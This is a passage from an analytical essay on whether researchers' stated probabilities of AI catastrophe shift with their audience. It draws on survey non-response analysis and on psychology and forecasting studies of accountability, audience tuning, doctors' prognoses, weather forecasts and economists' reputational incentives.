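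Testimony like this can show that shading happens. The forum commenter is a better witness to it than Coxon, because he knew both what he believed and what he had said, while Coxon had to infer his colleagues' beliefs from what they told him. But neither account can show how common shading is or how large it is on average. People who have never adjusted a number have nothing to report, and those who raise theirs for a worried audience may be less likely to notice or admit it.

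### No randomized test so far

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe either anonymously or under their own name. Bensinger offered all his respondents the same terms, and the experiments within ESPAI varied payment and wording but not privacy.

Bensinger could have made a weaker comparison without random assignment. He had at least some respondents' names, and people at the organizations he surveyed had published their own estimates. Comparing individuals' survey answers with their published estimates would have given a rough measure of the audience effect for a handful of people. He said from the start that he planned no analysis, and a reply to a reader who asked about further surveys described this one as a one-off.

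## Why public figures and survey medians cannot be compared directly

Volunteers edit an online list of publicly stated P(doom) figures. On 29 November 2026 it had 39 names, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are listed only as "above 0%". The median is 20% if those two are excluded and each range is replaced by its midpoint.

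The ESPAI median on the general version of the extinction question was 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The means are further apart, at about 36% for the list of public estimates and 18.3% for the 2024 survey. This gap could have arisen without anyone changing their estimate for an audience, although at face value it suggests that people raise their estimates in public, the opposite of what Bensinger suspected in 2021.

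### How firm the 20% is

The list's median depends on how one reads a few entries.

| Treatment of the list | Median |
|---|---|
| Midpoints of ranges | 20% |
| Lower ends of ranges | 10% |
| Upper ends of ranges | 30% |
| Midpoints, with Dario Amodei at 25% | 25% |
| Midpoints, with Geoffrey Hinton at 50% | 27.5% |

If the lower end of each range is used, the gap between the public figures' median and the 2024 survey disappears. The list gives Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, but the September 2025 statement it cites for him was 25%. Hinton has two entries, one of 10–20% and one above 50%, because he gives one estimate that takes other people's views into account and one that does not. The 20% median uses his lower entry. The choice of estimate for either man can therefore move the median by five points or more.

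Some midpoints are also numbers that nobody gave. Holden Karnofsky's entry of 10–90% comes from a 2022 post about what would happen if transformative AI arrived very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was criticizing overconfidence, but taking the midpoint of his range gives him a P(doom) of 50%.

The public estimates are also answers to different questions. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers the next decade, while Yampolskiy's figure covers a century. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 50% if someone builds superintelligence. Scott Aaronson's 5–50% includes any scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. By contrast, ESPAI respondents each read one of three fixed wordings, all within the same few weeks.

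### How a belief becomes an entry

The list includes only people whose views others want to hear. Several, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%), are known largely for their views on AI risk. Others are well known for different reasons, including two technology journalists, a live streamer and a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Few of these people were eligible for ESPAI, which invited only authors at six AI venues.

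Someone also has to ask for an estimate before it becomes public. Four of the 39 figures come from interviews by Liron Shapira, whose show *Doom Debates* is about whether AI will destroy humanity. His guests gave 5%, 12%, 85% and 85%. A researcher who finds the subject dull is unlikely to appear on such a show, and a newspaper has little reason to report that she puts the risk at 3%.

Some people don't give a number when asked. Altman called the risk big enough to take seriously, and Hassabis called it worth researching very carefully. Both run companies that build AI, so a number from either would make headlines. If that is why they avoid giving one, social pressure has kept their estimates out of the median of public estimates.

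A modest amount of such filtering would be enough to produce the gap. In the 2024 ESPAI, according to Portfolio, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%. On the list, counting midpoints, 18 of 37 people do, or 49%. Suppose that everyone on the list came from the population that ESPAI surveys and gave the same number in public as in the survey. People at 25% or above would then need to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to end up on the list:

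(18 ÷ 19) ÷ (26 ÷ 74) ≈ 2.7

This ratio doesn't seem high, given that people who expect a catastrophe write books about it and accept invitations to discuss it. The calculation doesn't prove that filtering explains the whole gap, and it leaves out the people on the list who aren't AI researchers. But it does mean the gap alone is no reason to believe in an audience effect.

### The Palisade interviews

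Usually nobody records how these filters worked, but Palisade Research, a non-profit, described them when it published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Palisade acknowledged in its FAQ that the sample was not representative. It had approached people through its contacts, those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented. Only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic.

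Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SMARTmania gives numbers for only these two of the 12. The volunteers' list includes Irving's 50%, taken from a post on X, but does not include Nanda.

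The 22 interviews led to 12 published videos, two widely reported numbers and one person on the list. The other ten videos may just have needed more editing, but until they appear, outsiders can't check whether the people in them are less worried than those in the published ones. Even if everyone in the 12 published videos was completely candid, their answers would be weak evidence of what their colleagues believe.

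The interviewees were also under pressure. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her when the conversation turned to marketing, because a laboratory pays her. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon that the companies are gambling with people's lives. An interviewee could have wanted to please the interviewer, the employer or both, and we can't tell which from a single attributed number.

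The list omits Marcus Williams of OpenAI as well as Nanda. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Williams put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Adding both would leave the list's median at 20%, because Nanda's estimate is below it and Williams's is above. But the list is short enough that a few omissions on the same side of the median could change it.

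### Which statement stays on the list

People who talk about AI risk for years make several statements about it, and the editor of a list has to choose which to include. The list gives Dan Hendrycks's estimate as above 80%, but two years before he gave that figure, his estimate was about 20%. The list dates Shane Legg's estimate of 5–50% to May 2025, but the interview it cites took place in 2011.

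The list gives a 2023 estimate of 50% for Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center. This was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same statement, he put human extinction and an AI takeover at about 20% each, with some overlap. ESPAI's question covers extinction and similarly severe disempowerment, so his answer to it might have been between 20% and 40%.

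Christiano's more recent statements don't replace his 2023 P(doom). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, Patel (2026) reported on his podcast, in the episode *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano saw a one in three chance that within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development down. That is the probability that such a system could exist, not that it causes a catastrophe. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel as a private citizen. If he gave a new P(doom), it would differ from the 2023 figure partly because of three years of AI progress and perhaps partly because of his new position.

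### Who answers ESPAI

The survey median may also misrepresent the profession's views, because most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. In 2023 the team found 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. This low rate leaves room for *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the ESPAI median is too high, and the true gap between public figures and the profession is larger than it looks.

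Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this with a vague invitation, which gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The $50 payment also gave people a reason to take part that was unrelated to their opinions. But the invitation included links to earlier surveys and some of the team's names and affiliations, so a recipient who looked into them could work out that the survey would ask about risk. In 2022, Grace sent invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

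About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried and another 5% of the least worried skipped the extinction question, and finds that the median would still be 5%.

The comparison with non-respondents found larger differences. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. These groups, which ESPAI reaches least well, most resemble the AI researchers on the public list. But the effect on the median may be small, because respondents from industry and academia both had a median of 5%. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there had a median of 10%, so better coverage of Asia might raise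 the overall median.

The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who had thought little about the subject, since they probably didn't take the survey to campaign about it. The team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal.

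This makes it unlikely that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5%. But the result could still be biased if the researchers who refuse to take the survey have thought about extinction risk and consider it a distraction. It's also unclear how much a 5% estimate means from someone who has never thought about the question.

### Researchers who refused or regretted it

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. The question on overall impact requires that assumption, but the three versions of the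 extinction question, which produced higher means, do not.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it, because he thought it encouraged baseless speculation about extinction. If people like him decline the next invitation, later editions will lose some of their sceptics. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored the email, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do more work. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email, and people eager to be heard. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers is consistent with her guess about junior people.

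Grace writes that around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and that they could see at most three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. To estimate how much refusals like Dietterich's could matter, suppose everyone who left would have put the chance of an extremely bad impact below 5%. The share giving at least 5% would then fall from 57.8% to about 49% (0.85 × 57.8%), which would only just take the median below 5%. This is close to a worst case for people who opened the survey, since many of those who left probably did so before they reached the third page.

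People who never opened the survey are harder to account for. In 2024 Grace added a link that let people explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people invited did so. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI progress, and the other to long-term risks getting attention at the expense of systemic problems.

### How wrong a 15% sample could be

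Suppose 45% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, which is within the range the 2023 survey found across its three versions of the extinction question. With a response rate of 15%, those respondents make up 0.15 × 45% = 6.75% of everyone invited. Nobody knows what the other 85% would have answered, so the true share could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of them would have given 10% or more, to about 92% (6.75% + 85%), if all of them would have.

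Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any share between 7% and 92%. The median could in principle be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because more than half of the answers are missing.

These extremes require very strange behaviour, though. For the true share to be 7%, practically every researcher with a high estimate would have had to respond to a vague email, while only about 9% of the others did. A less extreme calculation supposes that researchers with high estimates were *k* times as likely to respond as the rest. If *p* is the true share, the share in the survey is then:

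kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

Setting this to 45% gives p = 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55k). When *k* is 1, the survey is right and *p* is 45%. For *p* to be as low as 10%, *k* would have to be about 7.4. The largest difference in response rates that Grace and colleagues measured was the lower rate in industry, a factor of about 1.6. If high estimates raised response rates by this factor, the true share would be 34%, and if they lowered them by as much, it would be 57%.

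The 12 explanations from 2024 give a similar result. Suppose one in six non-respondents declined because of their views and would have given less than 10%, while the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The true share giving at least 10% would then be about 39%.

A range of roughly 34% to 57% therefore seems plausible, but this assumes that people's opinions don't affect whether they respond much more than their job or location does. The team could measure non-respondents' characteristics but not their opinions. The range also doesn't account for the possibility that respondents adjusted their answers.

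### Same questions, different people

Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI allows a closer comparison. He divided his argument into steps and gave a probability for each. Named reviewers estimated probabilities for the same steps, as did a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Because the wording was the same, the groups can't differ merely because one was thinking of extinction and the other of a less valuable future. In the equation for the gap between public and anonymous averages, Q − R is therefore close to zero, apart from the effect of any change in AI between the two sets of estimates.

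Comparing signed reviews with superforecasters' estimates does not separate the effect of having an audience from the effect of who was selected. People who agree to review a long report on AI risk usually know the arguments well, and some of them work on the problem. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions that resolve within a few months or years. The two groups might disagree just as much if everyone answered anonymously. Signing a review could also either raise or lower the estimate a reviewer gives.

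Asking the same reviewers for a second, anonymous set of estimates would hold both the people and the wording constant. But they would probably remember the numbers they had published, and some would repeat them just to be consistent.

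## How having to answer for a judgment changes it

A reviewer who repeats her published number to stay consistent is responding to *accountability*, which psychologists define as the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone. This differs from attribution, since someone named on a list of estimates may never have to defend hers, while a forecaster who uses an alias may have to explain every number to critical readers. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. The effect depends largely on whether people know the audience's views, whether they have already taken a position, and whether the audience judges their reasoning or their results.

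### Conforming, thinking harder and digging in

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted a different response in each of three situations. People who know what their audience thinks, and haven't yet committed themselves, will tend to adopt whatever position the audience accepts, because this saves effort. That position need not be moderate. For example, negotiators who must answer to their own side find it harder to compromise, probably because their side wants them to look tough.

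People who don't know their audience's views can't simply agree with them. Tetlock and colleagues expected such people to anticipate objections from several directions and so think more carefully, although they might also just move to the middle of the scale. People who have already taken a position will mostly look for reasons why they were right.

To test these predictions, the team asked 325 people about affirmative action, university tuition, a nuclear freeze and capital punishment, and randomly assigned them to answer either anonymously or expecting to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters told the anonymous group that nobody could trace their answers, and had them use a code number of their own choosing. Of the others, some learned that their partner was consistently liberal, some learned that the partner was consistently conservative,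 and some learned nothing about the partner's politics. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on the scales, and half marked their position first.

| Whom the participant expected to answer to | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, position first | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
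| A partner with unknown views | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal partner | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative partner | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7, and higher attitude scores indicate more liberal views. Among participants who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal partner were 0.69 points more liberal than the anonymous group, and those expecting a conservative partner were 0.43 points more conservative. The participants were mostly liberal, which may have made them less willing to move to the right.

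Participants who marked their position straight away hardly moved towards their partner's view. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had thought that conforming might be automatic. They concluded that the participants who did shift had tried to see the issue as their partner would. The written thoughts fit this explanation, since participants expecting a liberal partner listed an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts and 0.49 conservative ones, compared with 1.49 and 0.93 for those expecting a conservative. The experimenters had promised all of them that these notes would stay confidential. When the team controlled for the notes, the shift in attitudes shrank but did not disappear. So the audience seems to have changed what people thought as well as what they were willing to report.

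The complexity scores measure how far the notes recognized different sides of an issue and connected them. As predicted, an unknown partner led to more complex thinking (2.05 against 1.56), but only among people who hadn't yet taken a position. Among those who had, accountability made thinking simpler. All the averages are low, since a note that recognized two sides without connecting them scored 3. Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and this experiment could not measure accuracy because opinions on capital punishment have no outcome to check.

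### Answering for accuracy or for reasoning

Forecasts of political events can be checked against what happens. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment within a ten-month forecasting tournament. The researchers trained 1,850 forecasters and offered them 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They told one randomly chosen group that only accuracy would count. They told a second group that it would be judged on its forecasting process, using measures of effort and other forecasters' ratings of its written explanations. A third group was judged on both accuracy and process. The raters saw no names, so forecasters could answer for their reasoning without revealing who they were.

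Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts and scored them on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the group judged on process 0.33, and the group judged on both 0.30. When forecasters were scored individually, the differences between the groups were smaller and did not appear on every measure.

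A separate group that answered to nobody scored much worse, at 0.41. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that accountability improves forecasts, but they acknowledge that they did not assign people to this group at random and that it was not well matched with the comparison group. The group also received no feedback, which may have mattered as much as the lack of accountability.

These results are hard to apply to AI catastrophe. Forecasters judged on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. Doctors, central bankers and economists also find out whether their forecasts were right, but nobody can score an estimate of extinction risk in time to learn from it. People who state a P(doom) can answer for their reasoning, or for whether the audience likes the number, but not for their accuracy.

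The process group, which had to answer for its reasoning, wrote explanations that led raters to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group. The average revision helped about equally for both groups. But the process group's own forecasts were less accurate. Having to defend a P(doom) might similarly lead people to explain their estimates better without making them more accurate.

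### When speakers come to believe what they said

An anonymous survey can remove the effect of an audience only if people's beliefs have stayed the same. Tetlock, interviewed by Beck (2017), described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own when the audience is gone. In these cases, an anonymous survey could recover the original belief. But research on *audience tuning*, adapting a message to what the listener thinks, suggests that people don't always return to their original view.

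*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) describes the classic experiment, by Higgins and Rholes (1978). Participants read a short essay about a person whose behaviour could be interpreted as good or bad. They then described him to a listener who had to guess who he was. The experimenters had told them that the listener either liked or disliked him. Participants gave kinder descriptions to listeners who liked him and harsher ones to listeners who didn't. Their later memories of the original essay were biased in the same direction as their descriptions, even when the first memory test came two weeks later. People who expected to write a description but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to produce it.

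Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. They first attributed it to how people process information when they put it into words. Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) instead attribute it to *shared reality*, the experience of seeing something the same way as another person. On this account, speakers come to trust a description because someone else seems to share it, especially when the facts are uncertain. Echterhoff and colleagues found that the memory bias disappeared when the listener failed to identify the person described or belonged to an out-group whose judgment the speaker trusted less.

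### How well the memory effect has held up

Echterhoff and colleagues list five earlier papers that replicated the effect, three of which Higgins co-wrote. Other teams have since found it too, though often only under certain conditions. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* reports both tuning and biased recall, online and offline. *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication* found a memory effect only when people wanted to communicate with their audience. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* studied messages to a large online audience. The audience's attitude had no overall effect on messages or later impressions. Speakers adapted to the audience only if they saw it as both united and trustworthy.

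Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 students describe the same man to one listener who liked him and another who disliked him. The students adapted each description to its listener. The experimenters then told them that only one listener had identified the man correctly. On a scale from −5 to +5, the students' recall averaged 0.66 if the successful listener liked him and −0.01 if the successful listener disliked him. The difference was gone a week later among the 109 students who took a second test. The tone of the students' own messages didn't explain the bias in their memories, which is some evidence against the idea that people come to believe something because they said it.

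No large multi-laboratory replication seems to have tested the effect. One is badly needed, because the largest such attempt to reproduce a related finding failed, as *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses. That finding, from induced-compliance experiments, was that people who agree to argue against their own opinion move towards what they argued. The basic memory effect has more support than this finding, but it is unclear how long it lasts, and most of the evidence is about recalling descriptions of strangers rather than estimating probabilities.

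### What a later anonymous answer would miss

Suppose the researcher who believes 15% but tells sceptical colleagues 5% repeats the lower figure for a year. By then she has recalled the arguments for 5% more often than those against it, and she sincerely believes 9%, so she writes 9% in an anonymous survey. Someone who compares this with the 5% she tells her colleagues will conclude that they lower her reported estimate by four percentage points, although they lowered it by ten at the start of the year.

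Repetition alone might also bring a speaker's belief closer to the figure she gives. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies, with 31,184 participants, on people's tendency to rate statements as truer when they encounter them again. A speaker who keeps encountering her own figure in articles and podcasts may find it more convincing, although most such experiments test something quite different. Seeing colleagues' figures can also change her belief, even if she never has to answer to those colleagues.

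People who deliberately adjust what they say to suit an audience may be less likely to change their own opinion. Echterhoff and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Todorov in which some participants were explicitly told to tailor their description of a person to the audience. Their memories were still biased, but their impressions of the person were not, perhaps because they knew why they had described him that way. The forum commenter who unintentionally lowered his AI timelines lacked this awareness until he noticed the pattern. People with firm estimates may also be less susceptible, but many of Bensinger's respondents in 2021 described theirs as unstable.

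### A catastrophe estimate before different audiences

The experiments concerned policy opinions, political events and strangers' behaviour, so applying their findings to P(doom) requires inference. Suppose a researcher who has never published an estimate is preparing a talk for colleagues she knows are sceptical. She will probably lower her estimate, and lower it further if she spends the week before the talk imagining their objections. Some of those objections may be good, in which case the lower estimate could be the better one. She may still believe it after the talk if she respects her colleagues' judgment, but she is more likely to return to her original estimate if she thinks they haven't understood the problem.

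Someone who has already published an estimate of 30% has a reason to defend it and to give less thought to evidence against it. But people do sometimes change their published estimates. Dan Hendrycks, for example, made a large upward revision to his.

She may also misjudge how sceptical her colleagues are. Many ESPAI respondents attributed concerns about AI risk to misunderstanding, yet most wanted safety research to get more priority. A room of randomly chosen AI researchers is therefore close to an audience whose views she doesn't know. Having to answer to them could make her think more carefully, or it could lead her to pick a number nobody is likely to attack, like the moderate-sounding ones Bensinger complained about.

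A worried audience should push her number up. At a meeting of safety researchers, the increase is more likely to last, because she probably trusts the other participants on this subject and wants to work with them. A large television audience may be just as worried, but it can't question her. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish justifying a view to people who may know as much as the speaker from merely communicating it to people who know little about the subject. In one earlier study, the two had opposite effects on a common bias in judging other people. A television interview may therefore create pressure to raise the number without giving her much reason to check it.

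An AI company can reward or dismiss its employees, so they have a strong reason to say what it wants. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, where accountability could lead them to emphasize the information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, which was not always the most accurate. But this pressure may leave private beliefs largely intact. *The Role of Audience Status in Sharing Reality* describes an experiment in which students adapted their description of an employee to their audience, whether that was a company board member or a temporary worker of their own rank. Only those who wrote to the temporary worker later showed biased memories, because they trusted that audience more. If AI company staff respond in the same way, an anonymous survey would correct more for what they hide from executives than for what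 they have absorbed from colleagues.

The number an AI company wants to hear is also hard to identify, since customers may prefer a low one, while safety staff and regulators may find a low one irresponsible. In *Coping with accountability cross-pressures*, Green et al. (2000) studied people who answer to audiences with conflicting demands. They distinguished those who work out a complicated compromise from those who evade the decision by delaying it or passing it to someone else. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis could be evading in this sense when they avoid giving a probability, though they may also have no number they trust.

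## Named and confidential forecasts where the outcome became known

Doctors, weather forecasters and economists also give forecasts that their audiences may not welcome, and they find out within days or years whether they were right. Researchers can therefore compare what these forecasters said with what happened, and sometimes with what they privately believed. The private forecasts are mostly confidential rather than anonymous, because researchers usually had to know who made a forecast to match it with its outcome.

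### What doctors believe and what they would tell a dying patient

Lamont and Christakis (2001), in *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life*, surveyed 258 doctors who had referred 326 cancer patients to five Chicago hospices in 1996. They telephoned each doctor and asked for a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. Twenty questions and about two minutes later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a specific estimate. They later looked up when the patients had died.

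This comes close to measuring P − Q, the audience effect, because the same person estimated the same thing for two audiences in one phone call. The main weakness is that the conversation with the patient was hypothetical.

Doctors gave the researchers an estimate for 300 of the 311 patients with usable answers, but would have given a frank estimate to just over a third of these patients.

| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Share | Doctors' mean private estimate |
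|---|---|---|---|
| The same estimate | 111 | 37.0% | 117 days |
| A longer estimate | 85 | 28.3% | 81 days |
| A shorter estimate | 36 | 12.0% | 128 days |
| No estimate | 68 | 22.7% | 92 days |

The doctors' median private estimate was 75 days, and the median estimate they would have given patients was 90 days. The patients lived for a median of 26 days. Most of the error was therefore in the doctors' private estimates. Even if every doctor had shared that estimate with the patient, the median would still have been almost three times the actual median survival.

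Even the 15-day difference between 75 and 90 days may not be entirely an audience effect. The 90-day median leaves out the 68 patients whose doctors would have given no estimate, and doctors were more pessimistic about these patients (a mean of 92 days, compared with about 106 for the others). Leaving them out probably raises the median a little, even if no doctor changed an estimate.

Some doctors may also have forgotten their first answer, which the interviewer repeated only on request. This could explain why they tended to lengthen short estimates and shorten long ones, since a second guess often falls closer to the average. But forgetting should lead doctors to shorten estimates about as often as they lengthen them, and they lengthened them more than twice as often.

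The reductions are harder to interpret. Doctors who had referred at least two patients to hospices in the past quarter had odds of shortening an estimate, rather than repeating it, about 11 times as high as other doctors, but this figure is very uncertain because only 36 patients would have received a shorter estimate. Lamont and Christakis suggest that experienced doctors may know they are usually too optimistic and correct for this when speaking to patients. If so, the estimate meant for the patient may be closer to what the doctor really expects than the private "best estimate" given to the researchers.

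Some doctors also seem to have withheld their estimates because they doubted them. Those less than 50% confident in their estimate had more than four times the odds of giving the patient no number rather than a frank one.

### Rain forecasts and ruined picnics

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 20% of the days for which she forecasts a 20% chance of rain. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compares about 169,000 forecasts from the American broadcaster's website with rainfall at 42 locations. The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts were about five percentage points too high on average, and almost nine points too high between April and September.

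The popular explanation is that the company was trying to please its audience. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes an article in which the statistician Nate Silver wrote that people forgive a forecaster when predicted rain doesn't come but curse him when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the company, told Silver that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble".

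A simple model shows how such complaints could change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is *p* and reports *r*. Viewers' annoyance grows with the square of the error, and unexpected rain annoys them *w* times as much as unexpected sunshine. Their expected annoyance is:

wp(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

It is lowest when:

r = wp ÷ (wp + 1 − p)

If *w* is 1, the forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. She would report a belief of 5.5% as 20% if *w* were about 4.3, which seems plausible for an audience planning picnics. But the same *w* would turn a belief of 40% into a report of 74%, and Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Pressure from the audience could still explain the inflated low forecasts if complaints matter mainly at low probabilities, perhaps because people who hear 40% already take an umbrella.

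Bickel and Kim suggest a more mundane cause. The company's forecasters edited a verbal description, such as "partly cloudy", and software then adjusted the underlying numbers to fit, including the probability of rain. Any probability below 30% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. Rose, who made the remark about trouble, also explained this procedure to Bickel and Kim, and both explanations may be partly right. Nobody recorded what the forecasters privately thought about the chance of rain, so the data can't separate the effect of the audience from the effect of the software.

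Later forecasts had less of this bias overall. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined forecasts from 2008 to 2010 for one to nine days ahead and found that The Weather Channel's were on average about one percentage point too low. The upward bias in its next-day forecasts had fallen from 6.4 points to 0.6 in the warmer months but risen from 1.4 to 3.2 in the colder months. Viewers probably hadn't become more forgiving of forecasts that missed summer rain, so a change in procedure seems the likelier reason for the improvement.

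There is better evidence that the audience affected one number, 50%. The Weather Channel avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would take this to mean it didn't know. In the data from 2004 to 2006, its forecasts for eight days ahead gave 50% only 95 times and 60% 4,082 times. Bickel and colleagues point out that 50% is a strong statement where it rains on about a fifth of days. Avoiding it made the forecasts worse. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% might have a similar reason to say 40% or 60%.

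Public forecasts can also understate the chance of rain. Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, followed two media outlets in Oklahoma City for 14 months and found that both forecast too little rain. When they gave a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. In one outlet's forecasts for seven days ahead, rain followed a forecast of 0% slightly more often than a forecast of 20%. People in Oklahoma presumably dislike unexpected rain too, so knowing what an audience wants is not enough to predict which way its forecasters will err.

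### Why economists might copy each other or stand out

Economists have formally modeled forecasters who care about their reputation. In the 1990 model by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, some managers receive real information and others receive only noise, but nobody knows which are which. Those with real information tend to reach the same conclusion because they are learning about the same facts, so employers treat agreement as a sign of ability. A manager whose information contradicts an earlier colleague's decision may therefore copy the colleague. If both are wrong, employers may blame bad luck, but a manager who is wrong alone looks incompetent.

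In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen compared two kinds of reward for forecasters. In one of their models, clients judge a forecaster's ability by comparing her forecast with the outcome, so she wants them to think her information pointed to what happened. Her best guess lies between her information and what everyone expected beforehand. If clients take her forecast at face value, she therefore gains by moving it closer to the general expectation. Clients who understand this will stop taking her forecast at face value and will learn less from it.

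Their other model is a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster. Suppose nine economists forecast growth of 2%. A tenth thinks there is a 60% chance of 2% growth, a 25% chance of 3% and a 15% chance of 1%. If she also says 2%, all ten tie and she gets a tenth of the prize. If she says 3%, she has a 25% chance of winning the whole prize, so her expected winnings are two and a half times as large. Her expected squared error triples, from 0.4 to 1.2, but the contest doesn't penalize her for that.

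In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, the economist Owen Lamont studied forecasters who appeared under their own names in a *Business Week* survey. He found that they made more radical forecasts as they became older and more established, and that these forecasts were generally less accurate. He took this as evidence that reputation affects what forecasters publish. Young economists may stay close to the consensus while employers are judging them, whereas a well-known economist can survive a large error and may get more attention for an unusual forecast. But older forecasters might instead trust their own theories too much, in which case they would be just as radical in private.

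Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, provides a rough check by repeating Lamont's test on a confidential survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. His results contradicted Lamont's. Economists usually call this survey anonymous because it releases individual forecasts without names, but it is confidential in the sense used here because the bank can follow the same forecaster from one survey to the next.

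Stark argues that a methodological difference between the surveys can account for both results. The obvious candidate is the use of names, since an economist can't become famous for a bold forecast if nobody knows she made it. If so, publicity pushes established forecasters away from the consensus, and stubbornness alone does not explain the behavior of Lamont's older forecasters. However, the surveys also drew on different groups of forecasters, so comparing them provides weaker evidence than comparing named and confidential forecasts from the same economist would.

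### When US rate-setters learned that the public would read their words

In 1993, members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their past meetings. The Fed then decided to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. Members had spoken at the earlier meetings without expecting outsiders to read every word, and many of them attended later meetings knowing the transcripts would be published.

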